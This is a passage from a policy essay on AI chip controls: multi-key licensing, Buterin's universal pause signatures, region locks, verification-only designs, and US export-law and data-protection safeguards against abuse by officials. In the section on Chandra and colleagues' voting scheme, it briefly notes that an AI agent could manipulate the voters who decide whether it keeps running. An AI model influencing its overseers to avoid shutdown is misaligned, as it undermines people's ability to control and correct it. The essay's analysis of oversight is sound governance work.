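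Under the 1-of-5 rule, the state could also keep signing licences for its old chips during those years. Under 3-of-5, three of the other holders could block licences for those chips. That risk might deter a state from leaving, but it would also give every holder a reason to start building its own factories before any dispute began.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether a state would gain from breaking an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of *U*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If *P* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *W* is the first defector's chance of winning it otherwise, breaking the agreement pays when

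*U* × (1 − *P*) × *W* > 1

If *U* = 1.5 and *P* = 0.1, which are illustrative guesses, the state gains by cheating only if *W* is above about 0.74. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips might reasonably put *W* at 0.9. The left side would then be about 1.2, so the state would gain by cheating.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verified what chips were doing would probably be more stable than one that enforced rules on them, which counts against their own more ambitious design. Under verification alone, if one side cheated, the other could respond immediately. Under enforced rules, the honest side would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips.

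### Choosing the holders

States aren't the only parties that could hold keys. For control within one country, Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might be powerful enough to bargain for a vote. A company with a vote would be voting on whether its competitors could operate, so it would be a poor choice under any rule that let it block a licence alone.

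*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two competing AI institutes that each worry the other will take risks, so they openly give each other some control over how they use the technology. The simplest version of this arrangement is a program that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. Sharing control this way could restrain two reckless institutes, but they could also use it to coordinate against a third.

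Requiring a court to sign every licence would be too slow, since a busy judge could hold up every renewal. A court key would be more useful as an alternative to the regulator's. If a chip accepted a licence signed with either key, a judge who found a refusal unlawful could sign the licence herself, and the regulator couldn't defeat her ruling by delaying. This protection would still depend on judges whom the government couldn't easily replace.

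Universities, professional associations and privacy groups may be more willing than officials to defy a minister, but they are less able to protect a key from a foreign intelligence service, and many depend on public money. Under a rule that needs only one signature, adding a sixth independent holder of this kind cuts the chance of a wrongful shutdown from 0.00001 to 0.000001 but raises the chance of licensing a dangerous run from 0.41 to 0.47. Whether someone would accept that exchange depends on whether they mainly fear persecution or catastrophe.

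Chandra and colleagues would let the people an AI agent affects decide whether it runs. Their scheme sets a higher threshold for starting an agent than for keeping it running. If an agent needed a net support of 50 to start and 20 to continue, one with a net support of 30 could keep running but couldn't be started. This prevents small changes in opinion from repeatedly switching the agent on and off. The scheme assumes that somebody has verified that each voter is a separate person, because its formula rewards having more voters, which would make fake ones very effective. Chandra and colleagues think the main unsolved problem is that the agent itself could manipulate the voters.

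The number of institutions holding keys matters less than who can give them orders. A proposed group of key holders is too weak if one person could direct enough of them to block a licence.

### Replacing a holder

Key holders will sometimes have to be replaced, because governments fall and organisations close. FlexHEG would let an update change both the list of signers and the number of signatures required. If every holder had to sign such an update, any one of them could veto its own removal, but if three of five signatures were enough, three holders could expel the other two, appoint allies in their place and control all five keys. Changing the holders therefore needs more signatures than issuing an ordinary licence, though if it needed four of five, two uncooperative holders could still block a replacement.

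Fixing the keys in the chip's circuits makes it harder to replace a key holder. A chip with five separate permanent keys would keep accepting a government's signature even after that government had ceased to exist. With one shared key, the holders could issue new shares without changing the chip. In the earlier example, they would draw a different line through the same 7 and hand out new points. But any two former holders who had secretly kept their old points could still work out the key, and the chip would accept their signature.

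Ansari lists a signatory that doesn't respond among the open problems. A chip can't safely treat silence as consent, as American drug law does for human trials, because the chip's owner could block any objection. It has to treat a key holder's silence as a refusal. If one of five governments collapsed and stopped signing, a 5-of-5 rule would therefore stop every chip when its current licence ran out, while a 1-of-5 rule would let the chips keep running as long as the other four continued to sign.

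## Building controls that can do less

Dividing the signing keys changes who must agree to use a chip's off-switch, but the switch still exists. A designer could instead leave it out, or build one that can only turn off everyone's chips at once. Limits like these would bind any controller, so they don't depend on choosing trustworthy key holders. But they make the control less effective against a developer who really is dangerous.

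### Proof without an off-switch

A chip built only for verification lets its owner prove how she used it but can't stop her from using it as she likes. For example, a developer with FlexHEG's security processor could show which safety tests she had run. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, she would have to reveal very little. She might prove that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without disclosing the actual figure.

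They argue that verification wouldn't make it much easier for governments to abuse their power, because the user always knows what she is proving and can refuse an illegal demand. This is an advantage over hidden monitoring, since she can also show the demand to a judge.

But Aarne and Petrie also say that verification generally relies on the threat of punishment outside the chip, such as a ban on further chip sales. Once a government can impose that, developers who refuse verification risk being punished, and their refusal also looks like a sign of guilt. Suppose 2 developers out of 100 are breaking the rules and always refuse to prove anything, while each of the 98 honest ones has a 1 per cent chance of refusing on principle. About three developers will refuse, and two of them will be cheats. An official who assumes that anyone who refuses is cheating will usually be right, but will wrongly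 suspect the honest developer. The November 2026 rule on remote access already contains a presumption of this kind, against chip suppliers whose customers won't provide enough information.

Verification could also let governments enforce new demands. A ban on training models with dissidents' books is hard to enforce if nobody can check the training data. If developers could prove what their data contained, a government could order them all to prove that they had left the books out. Aarne and Petrie reply that information technology already makes surveillance fairly easy for a determined state, but this applies more to phone calls and payments than to training data.

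Some supporters of chip tracking think such fears are exaggerated. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers critics who called one plan an "Orwellian dystopia". Under that plan, China and the United States would both know where all the AI chips were, so neither would have to trust the other to keep a deal. A list of locations reveals much less than a record of what each chip computed.

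Verification alone is less safe because proving a violation doesn't stop it. Aarne and Petrie concede that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to care about sanctions. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying wages, and verification to a later tax audit. They want both because they aim to prevent dangerous training runs, and an audit comes afterwards. If an agreement based on verification alone collapsed, every party could also immediately use its unrestricted chips for the work it had promised to avoid.

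A government could undo this safeguard with a software update, because FlexHEG's processor can block work as well as record it, and only a setting limits it to verification. Designers could make the limit firmer by leaving out the circuits that let the processor interrupt the AI chip, but then nobody could add enforcement later if it became necessary.

### One signature for every chip

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin proposed an off-switch for industrial AI hardware. A Chinese edition of his essay, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), describes a trusted chip that would keep the hardware running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the switch couldn't be used to single anyone out.

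He wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, "to buy more time for humanity to prepare", as Windows Central quotes him. The remaining 1 to 10 per cent would presumably be consumer computers and other machines outside the scheme. He thinks a cut that large could decide whether people won a fast-moving contest with a runaway AI.

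Buterin would use this only if liability rules weren't strong enough. Those rules would make people who used AI to cause harm pay for it. The companies that built or supplied the system might also have to pay, since many users couldn't afford to. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked computers liable, which would give them a reason to secure their machines. But lawsuits don't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), he argues that governments exempt their own forces from safety rules by default. Identical signatures would make such an exemption hard to arrange.

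They protect a civilian in the same way. A common type of digital signature is 64 bytes long, so three of them would fit in a text message. If a government cut a laboratory's internet connection, a friend could copy the week's signatures from any other data centre in the world and bring them on a memory stick.

The three bodies could cheat by announcing a pause and secretly passing the signatures to a favoured army. Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. The army's chips would then run only if everyone else could see the signatures too.

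The scheme would take years to become effective, because it can't be applied to chips already sold. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new industrial chip had the device. After three years the older chips would still provide an eighth of the total, and after four a sixteenth. A 90 per cent cut would not be possible until the fourth year, and a 99 per cent cut not until the seventh, even if consumer chips were excluded from the total.

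The larger problem is whether anyone would ever use it. Withholding the signatures would stop hospitals' diagnostic systems and banks' fraud checks along with the dangerous project. A reckless developer might reasonably bet that three international bodies wouldn't do that over one suspicious training run. The US government had a similar problem in the 1950s, when it threatened nuclear retaliation even for limited attacks and critics doubted it would follow through. The threat of a universal pause might deter the whole industry from racing towards an obvious disaster, but it would do much less to deter one developer from taking a risk that others could only suspect.

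According to Coinlive, one critic called the idea naive because nobody would enforce it with military power. Buterin agreed that it was a daunting task and added that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. The pause could also happen by accident, since a single missing signature would trigger it. If each body had a 1 per cent chance each year of failing to sign, the world's AI data centres would stop about once every 34 years.

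A small change could make the scheme selective again. If each chip model needed its own signature, the signers could stop a model that only one company used. A firmware update could also make particular chips ignore the signatures, so the manufacturer's update key would need the same protection as in any licensing scheme.

### Locks on places

A region lock lets a chip run only near an approved server, called a landmark. Like a location check, it measures distance by signal delay, but it stops an out-of-range chip instead of reporting it to an official.

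Aarne and Petrie like region locks because they think the owner of a landmark server can decide where chips may work but can't discriminate between devices. That seems slightly too optimistic. Even if chips never identify themselves, the owner can see which internet address a request comes from and could stop answering requests from one building. An intermediary that hid the addresses would help, but it would have to be close by, because a detour would add delay and make the chips appear farther away.

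A landmark is also harder to abuse if it serves a large area. Switching off one that serves everything within 500 kilometres might stop thousands of companies, and the public would notice. A landmark that serves only a 5-kilometre circle around a developer's own data centre is effectively an off-switch for that developer. A law that set a minimum radius, or let chips use any of several landmarks with different owners, would make it harder to cut off a single developer this way.

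Region locks can prevent smuggled chips from working, but they don't stop a dangerous developer who is in an approved region or who rents approved chips from abroad. Someone who stole a landmark's signing key could also set up a copy of the landmark in a forbidden country, where smuggled chips would then run normally.

### Computing that nobody can switch off

Aarne and Petrie suggest that FlexHEG devices could always allow some minimum of computing, even after their permission had expired. They compare this guarantee to a bill of rights. A chip would run anything if it could confirm that it belonged to a small cluster with slow outside connections. Certain authorities could also approve a particular workload, such as answering questions with a model they had found safe, and no later authority could withdraw that approval.

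The small-cluster rule would guarantee that nobody could censor small models everywhere. Aarne and Petrie would set the size to match what criminals could get anyway, for example by linking consumer chips. Suppose it was 64 H100s. At 40 per cent efficiency, they could do the training for AlphaFold 2, which took fewer than 10²³ operations, in at most

10²³ / (64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.9 × 10⁶ seconds, or 45 days

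The minimum of 64 chips would be enough for serious biology. That would help university laboratories, but it is worrying if a similar model could help design a pathogen. Better algorithms would let the same 64 chips produce more capable models each year. Developers might also combine several small clusters over the internet, as start-ups already do with ordinary clusters.

Permanent approval would protect services that people depend on, but it would also prevent officials from correcting a mistake. In June 2026, the US government said a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. If chips had carried a permanent approval for Fable 5, no licence issuer could have stopped them from running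 the flawed version.

The guarantee would also probably not cover updated versions of an approved model. A chip would probably recognise an approved model by comparing a hash of the model's weights with a list of approved hashes, and any change to the weights would change the hash. A developer who changed the weights to fix a security flaw would therefore need a new approval. An official who disliked her could withhold it indefinitely, leaving her with an increasingly outdated model.

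Both guarantees need protection against later updates. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest version lets owners decline updates, so they would install only those that gave them more freedom. But then nobody could force them to fix a security hole or accept a new restriction if a new danger emerged. Aarne and Petrie also warn that the guaranteed minimum would be very hard to build into early versions of FlexHEG, so the first chips with locks might well come without it.

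### Which chips, and who may inspect them

Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, not in personal communication devices. This would prevent a government from using the system to disable a journalist's laptop. Buterin would also exclude personal computers, and adds that an attempt to extend his scheme to them would meet strong resistance because people would hate having to connect their own computers every week for permission.

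Even with the exclusion, a malicious group could run or adapt a stolen model on gaming chips, because Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically weaker at AI than its data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie accept this, partly because so many gaming chips are already in people's homes that new restrictions would achieve little. The exclusion also gives the journalist only limited protection, because her laptop probably can't run a leading AI model. If she uses one through a website, whoever can stop the data centre can cut off her access.

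A government could extend the controls to more chips by changing the definition of an AI chip. But it couldn't easily add a lock to a laptop that lacks the necessary circuits, so it would have to wait until people replaced their machines. That delay is worth having, though it might last only a few years.

Outsiders also need to inspect the designs to check that a control can't select users. A secret command for stopping one device would turn Buterin's scheme into an ordinary off-switch. Aarne and Petrie say that commercial chipmakers often compromise on security testing as they rush to beat competitors. They would prefer non-profit, open-source components, such as those from the OpenTitan security-chip project, and would give independent researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. The researchers' findings would also help people who wanted to defeat the control. Inspection supports the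 other limits but can't replace them, because a design open to inspection can still have licences that openly select users.

### A minister against one developer

A government can force a developer's model offline without chip controls. The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 in a private letter, and the model was offline the same day, according to Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026). Officials later let some "trusted" American organisations use the related Mythos 5 before other customers. OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

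These hardware limits would have made no difference, because the order went to the company. They can only stop a government from gaining a less visible method.

Suppose a minister wants that quieter method because a company's chatbot keeps giving accurate answers about his finances. The company uses 20,000 of the 4 million chips that a control covers, or 0.5 per cent, in a district it shares with many other firms. If each chip needed its own licence, he could quietly let the company's licences expire.

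He can't stop the chips with verification alone. He can repeatedly demand proof and punish the company when it refuses or falls behind, but each demand gives the company evidence it can take to court. This slows him down, though perhaps not by much in a country without independent courts.

Under Buterin's scheme, he would have to persuade one of the three bodies to stop the other 3.98 million chips as well. That protects the company almost completely, unless he can get a selective update from the manufacturer. With a region lock, he would have to close the whole district, which also protects the company, but it would lose that protection if it moved to a site of its own.

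A guaranteed minimum number of chips would only limit what the minister gained from refusing the company's licences. The chatbot could keep running if it had permanent approval, so he couldn't silence the company at once. But he could still stop it from competing, because it could train new models only on its 64 guaranteed chips, where a run that used to take 90 days would take 77 years.

Limiting the controls to data-centre chips would not protect this company, because it uses those chips. People could still run a small version of its model at home if the company had published one. Open designs would help only against a hidden switch.

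Most of the obstacles would remain if the chatbot were instead a model that helps people make biological weapons and the minister were an honest regulator.

| Design | Minister against a critic | Regulator against a dangerous developer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate licence for each chip | Succeeds quietly | Succeeds when the licences expire |
| Verification only | Slower and more visible | May find the danger, but needs another way to stop it |
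| One signature for every chip | Fails unless he stops everyone | Fails unless she stops everyone |
| Region lock | Must close the district | Must close the district |
| Guaranteed minimum | Can block large new projects only | Can't stop an approved model or a small cluster |
| Data-centre chips only, open design | Can still use any openly selective control | Can't reach work on gaming chips |

### The price of not being able to choose

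Selective controls are easy to abuse because using them does so little harm overall. Suppose officials stop chips whenever the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the harm from the shutdown, and that the disaster would do five times as much harm as stopping every chip in the world. If officials could only stop every chip, they would act when the chance of disaster rose above 20 per cent. If they could instead stop just one company's chips, making up 0.5 per cent of the total, and the harm from the shutdown fell in proportion, they would act when the chance rose above 0.1 per cent.

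A company with a 10 per cent chance of causing the disaster would therefore lose its chips under a selective control but keep them under Buterin's. Silencing his critic would likewise cost the minister 200 times as much if everyone else had to stop too. Any design that makes it 200 times as expensive to persecute a company also makes it 200 times as expensive to shut that company down for good reason.

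This trade-off would disappear if chips could detect dangerous work, because the same rules could then apply to everyone and stop only dangerous projects. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is possible for deliberate misuse, because the harm often depends on what somebody does with the result. A program that finds weaknesses in a computer system is as useful to a thief as to the system's owner. A trusted outsider could confirm to the chip who was running a program and why, but would then have the power to decide whose work could continue. A uniform limit on the size of training runs avoids that problem, though it stops harmless large runs and misses dangerous small ones.

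A non-selective design gives up less safety when someone could stop the developer by other means. If a company rents chips openly in Ohio, police with a warrant can close the data centre, so an off-switch for the chips would mainly make the shutdown faster and more secret. An off-switch adds much more against a cluster that has been smuggled or that a foreign government protects. This suggests using non-selective controls for chips at known sites and keeping individual off-switches for chips that have disappeared.

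Aarne and Petrie discuss something similar. A government that wanted to cheat on a verification agreement could claim that some of its chips had gone missing, and the other parties could regain confidence if they were able to deny licences to those chips. But an official who could add a critic's chips to the list of missing ones would again be able to shut off chips selectively, so owners would need a way to prove that their chips were still in place before the chips were disabled.

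## Laws that limit what a controller may do

Limits built into chips would take years to reach most data centres. A legislature could set legal limits much sooner by specifying who may use a control, for what purpose, and who must review its use. In the United States, the law behind chip export licences leaves out most of the usual protections against unfair officials. Lawmakers can also withdraw a protection just when people need it, as Congress did with census records in 1942.

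### Safeguards and the abuses they answer

Sastry and colleagues end their paper with a list of safeguards, which they would put into statute where possible. They don't say which abuse each safeguard is meant to prevent, but this is fairly easy to work out.

| Safeguard | Abuse it answers |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope, leaving out small-scale and non-AI computing | Officials extend a control from frontier developers to universities and ordinary users |
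| Limits on the data regulators may request | Officials use safety reports to collect trade secrets or watch critics |
| Public rulemaking, with a published draft and time for comments | An agency and one large company settle the rules in private |
| Whistle-blower protection | Managers silence staff who notice a favour or a vendetta |
| Inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator | Nobody independent of the decision-makers can read the files |
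| Judicial review | Officials refuse or delay permission without a lawful reason |
| Regular revision | An old threshold spreads to harmless projects as computing gets cheaper |
| Public reports | Unequal treatment stays hidden because each customer knows only her own case |

They propose reviewing thresholds, lists of controlled chips and methods of detecting violations at least once a year. Their model is the US programme for dangerous germs and toxins, which by law must review its list every two years. They also think a narrow scope is practical, because they estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centres. To limit what regulators learn, they suggest hardware that could report a single yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules.

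Most of these safeguards help somebody notice an abuse, but only a court can order an unwilling agency to stop. The safeguards other than courts also depend on people whom a president may be able to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors.

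### What US export law leaves out

American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, consider comments and explain their final choice. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to overturn it. These duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip sales, removes most of them. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from three groups of provisions:

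- **Section 553**, which requires public notice and comment. BIS took comments on its November 2026 remote-access rule, but this section didn't oblige it to.
- **Sections 554 to 559**, which include the procedures for formal hearings. An exception restores a hearing for companies that BIS wants to fine, but not for companies that want a licence.
- **Sections 701 to 706**, which let courts set aside arbitrary decisions and order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably.

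There are good reasons for some of this. If BIS published a draft ban and took comments for 60 days, buyers would stock up in the meantime. Officials may also be relying on intelligence that they can't discuss in open court. But stockpiling isn't a concern when BIS refuses a single licence, since the applicant can't ship without one, and judges already handle secret evidence in other national-security cases.

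The act does give applicants some rights on paper. Under section 4815 of the U.S. Code, BIS must decide quickly, keep applicants informed and explain any refusal. Congress added that most decisions should take about 30 days, but that target isn't binding. An applicant who has waited six months without an answer can't use the ordinary lawsuit to force one, and a customer who rents chips from the applicant has no right even to know why an application was refused.

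Courts will still hear claims that officials broke the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but these claims are hard to win. BIS blacklisted the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel in 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the law didn't allow blacklisting for human-rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company hadn't shown the obvious violation that such a claim requires.

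Secrecy makes unequal treatment harder to prove. BIS must withhold information about licence applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest, according to the text on GovInfo. This protects sellers' trade secrets, but it also lets the Secretary, whose department made the licensing decisions, choose what to reveal. An employee who told a newspaper about a favour might lose whistle-blower protection, which generally doesn't cover public disclosures that a statute forbids. She could still report the favour to an inspector general.

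The president must explain proposed changes in the export regulations to two congressional committees in advance, and the Commerce Secretary must send Congress a report every December. The report must include processing times and a summary of licences approved for sales to proscribed persons, but it need not list refusals.

### Whether the revenue shares are legal

US officials have twice sought a share of Nvidia's sales to China, first 15 per cent on the H20 chip in 2025 and later 25 per cent on the H200. Section 4815 bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. A payment that officials demand before issuing a licence seems to fit those words. The government could reply that the share was a price for the sales themselves, and that Nvidia agreed to it, but this distinction is weak because Nvidia couldn't make the sales without the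 licences.

The Constitution is a further obstacle because it provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax of 0.125 per cent on exported cargo. The government had called it a fee for harbour services, but the Court said a fee must match the service, and this one depended on the cargo's value. The H20 share was 120 times as high and also depended on value.

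The government's best argument on the H20 may be that the ban on export taxes doesn't cover chips that go straight from a Taiwanese factory to China, because they are never exported from an American state. It isn't clear that officials relied on this argument. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics.

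The H200 duty has a firmer legal basis. The administration imposed it under a 1962 law that lets the president adjust imports to protect national security, and the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that this power covers charges as well as quotas. But collecting an import duty meant bringing the chips into the United States, so they are exported from a state when they leave for China. A challenger could cite a 1901 case in which the Court struck down a stamp tax on shipping documents because it was in effect a tax on exports. The exemption for chips used in American data centres would help this argument because it means a larger share of the duty falls on exported chips. The United States also normally refunds most of the import duty on goods that are later exported, so the duty can raise money from Chinese sales only if officials refuse that refund.

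The 15 per cent share therefore looks hard to defend, while the 25 per cent duty might survive a legal challenge. Legal scholars and judges may disagree, and *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) notes that critics have questioned the duty too.

A ban on export taxes also needs somebody willing to enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Can’t Pay US 15% Unless Trump’s Plan Formalised, Says CFO* reported in August 2025 that Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress believed the company could use its licences without paying until it saw "a true regulatory document". Nvidia warned in a filing that a government request for a share of revenue might expose it to litigation and help competitors without such an arrangement. Nvidia was well placed to ask a court for a ruling, but it would have been suing the government that decides on its next licence. Ordinary taxpayers usually can't sue over a payment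 somebody else makes.

Turning the payment into a duty helped in one way, because importers can challenge duties in the Court of International Trade. A judge could therefore examine the 25 per cent charge more easily than a private bargain over a licence.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon have a formal role in licensing. The AI Overwatch Act would treat the sale of advanced chips to China and a few other countries much like an arms sale. The Act is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, so it too was not yet law, and its final text was not public, in early December 2026. Eastland reports that it aims to block countries of concern from buying chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

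By November, according to The Korea Times, the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres, but Trump had not spoken in favour of the act. He may sign it anyway. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump needs the defence bill for military spending and will have to accept almost anything in it.

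As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have required officials to send two committees a copy of each application for a licence to sell chips at least 30 days before approving it. The papers would have named the buyer, the quantity and every licence condition. Officials would also have had to certify that the chips wouldn't help a foreign military and that American customers would still have enough. Congress could then have blocked the sale with a joint resolution. The bill would also have cancelled existing licences.

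Such papers would probably have revealed a revenue share written into an H20 licence, but perhaps not one collected through a separate import duty.

Blocking a sale would be much harder, because the president can veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote. Even with the new majorities that Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. The bill copies a 1976 law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to stop an arms sale under that law, and none succeeded.

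He thinks Congress gets most of its influence in confidential talks before the formal notice. A senior committee member can ask for a "hold" on a sale, and diplomats usually wait until they have settled the objection. But the hold is only a custom, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

The January 2026 version of the act also had a stricter part that would require officials to refuse licences for the most powerful chips, with no waiver. Officials couldn't charge for approving these sales because they would have no power to approve them. But, as Khawam points out, a ban can outlast its reasons. For example, Congress passed the satellite export rule regretted in the Townhall column in 1998 and didn't let presidents loosen it until January 2013.

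Both versions require notice only when officials are about to approve a sale. An official could refuse a licence to a company he disliked, or never answer its application, without having to report it. The act would therefore guard against approving sales too freely or for the wrong reasons, but not against withholding licences to punish a company.

A court protects a company that officials have singled out better than a legislature does, because it has to consider the company's case even if the company is unpopular, whereas a legislator can ignore it. But a court can't act until somebody sues, and when the official and the seller both gain from a deal, neither has much reason to. A legislative committee can investigate without a plaintiff. The dispute over who negotiated the H200 terms became public after a House committee questioned Nvidia's lawyer, though it had taken an election defeat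 for the president's party and a scandal at Nvidia to give Congress much interest in such questions.

### How a promise about census records failed

Legal limits also fail when lawmakers change them. In the 1929 census law, Congress promised that officials would use people's answers only for statistics and that only the Census Bureau's sworn staff would see individual forms. In March 1942, three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to any government agency that requested them in writing for use in the war.

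The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later traced what the Census Bureau did. Its staff had tabulated where people of Japanese descent lived on the West Coast, in some cities block by block. The tables contained no names, but they helped the army plan the removal of more than 110,000 people to camps. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, whose department ran the Secret Service, asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese descent in the Washington area. The bureau sent a list of 79 people within about a week.

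The 1943 disclosure was apparently legal because Congress had suspended the promise, and people who had answered truthfully in 1940 couldn't take their answers back. The power to share the records expired in 1947, but Anderson and Seltzer didn't publish their evidence about the list until 2007.

A chip registry could fail chip owners in the same ways. Even tables without names can harm them, because if a district has only one large data centre, a table of chips by district reveals what chips the centre's owner has. During a war or after a frightening AI accident, officials would also most want the full record, and legislators would be least inclined to refuse.

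Current American export law protects chip owners' information less than the census law protected households' information. Section 4820 of the U.S. Code lets officials share licensing information, case by case, with agencies that have no part in enforcing export controls. The Justice Department's *Disclosure Information Collected Under Export Administration Act*, a legal opinion on an earlier export law, concluded that the law's confidentiality clause kept trade information from the public but wasn't meant to keep it from other federal agencies. If Congress put a registry under similar rules, an intelligence agency might be able to get the list without a wartime suspension of confidentiality.

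### European limits on AI regulators

The European Union has stricter rules for officials who supervise AI. Under Article 78 of its AI Act, they may request only data they strictly need to assess a system's risk and exercise their powers. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data they obtain once they no longer need it for the original purpose. When the European Commission asks the developer of a general-purpose model for information, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel any fine the Commission imposes on such a developer.

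Limiting officials to the original purpose is called purpose limitation, which is also a basic rule of EU data protection law. That law covers only information about people, so it would protect a director's name and passport in a cloud provider's customer file but not the number of chips her company owns. The AI Act's confidentiality rule fills part of this gap because it also protects business information.

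The protection in Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information and warnings, and it doesn't override duties to give evidence under national criminal law. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so a country's intelligence service works under that country's own rules.

European lawmakers have also changed the purpose of a database. In 2003 the EU began operating Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to determine which country should handle each application. A 2013 law opened it to police investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. The police had to meet conditions before searching, but many people in the database had given their fingerprints under the earlier rules.

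Europeans have one protection that the people on the 1943 list lacked. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires officials to process personal data for specified purposes. The US Constitution has no comparable rule about the purpose of data. The Charter also binds the EU's lawmakers, and in 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for at least six months. But companies can rely on the Charter's data protection much less than people can, so it would be an uncertain defence for a chip owner.

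### Remedies that are harder to reverse

A future legislature might repeal a promise, so the present one can try to leave it with less to misuse. Several methods would do this, with different drawbacks.

| Remedy | What a later government must do to get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause (an expiry date for a power) | Renew the power or find it in another law | Useful powers may lapse too |
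| Deletion duty | Change the law and wait for new records to build up | Investigators lose the history |
| Custody outside the executive | Move the records or take over the custodian | Searches take longer |
| Treaty obligation | Withdraw or persuade the other states | Corrections need foreign consent |
| Limit fixed in hardware | Replace the chips or change their firmware | Officials can't respond to a new danger |

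**Sunset clauses** make a law expire unless its supporters win another vote, but a president may be able to extend the controls without one. The main US export-control law was lapsed for most of the period between 1994 and 2018, yet presidents declared emergencies and kept nearly the same controls in force under a different law. A sunset clause for chip controls would therefore have to forbid officials from using other powers to continue them. It should also cover equipment, because a chip built with a required off-switch still has it after the law lapses.

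**Deletion** fully protects past records if officials carry it out. Congress already requires it for records of gun buyers, because many Americans fear that a future government would use a list of owners to confiscate their guns. When the FBI approves a buyer, it must destroy the identifying details within 24 hours. But deletion also prevents some enforcement. In 2002, when the FBI could keep records for up to 90 days, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the FBI had used them over six months to begin recovering guns in 235 cases. It estimated that next-day deletion would have prevented 228 of those.

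The same rule would suit location checks on chips, where an official mostly needs to know that a chip is still in the right country. If officials kept the results for one month instead of five years, somebody who seized the database would get about a sixtieth of the history. Officials can't delete a registry's current list of owners, though. US exporters must also keep records for five years, so a government could rebuild some of the history by demanding files from each company.

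**Outside custody** makes each search depend on somebody who doesn't work for the president. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, left the records with the phone companies, and required the agency to get a court's approval for its search terms. In 2016 the agency had approval for 42 targets but still received about 151 million records, partly because it could also collect records from the targets' contacts. An outside custodian of a chip registry would need limits on both who may ask for a search and how much each search returns. Court officials might be suitable custodians because they are harder for a minister to dismiss than his own staff.

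**Treaties** involve other governments that can complain, but an agreement to share data with inspectors doesn't by itself limit what a government does with the data at home. For example, the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires officials to disclose companies' information to other federal agencies to enforce that law "or any other law" (22 USC 6744, *Confidentiality of information*). The same section requires notice before an agency releases information in the national interest, so a company could object to such a release, but perhaps not to its data reaching the tax authorities. A chip treaty would therefore need its own limits on what the data may be used for, and a way for chip owners to complain to somebody outside their own country. A president might still withdraw from it, as George W. Bush did from a missile-defence treaty in 2002 after giving six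 months' notice.

**Limits fixed in hardware** last longest because Congress can't add missing circuits to chips by passing a law. But the manufacturer's firmware key could still be used to sign an update that brings back selective control. A legislature could make signing such an update a crime and let any affected owner sue the manufacturer. A later government would then have to repeal the law in public before it could order the update, which would give owners some warning.

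## Whether uncontrolled computing power would concentrate power more

The abuses described so far are a reason to reject chip controls only if people would be safer from such abuses without the controls. Supporters doubt this, arguing that a few companies and governments already hold most AI computing power and that, without outside monitoring, one of them could use it to take over a country. Critics reply that the people most likely to attempt this are the ones who would run the controls.

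### The world without controls

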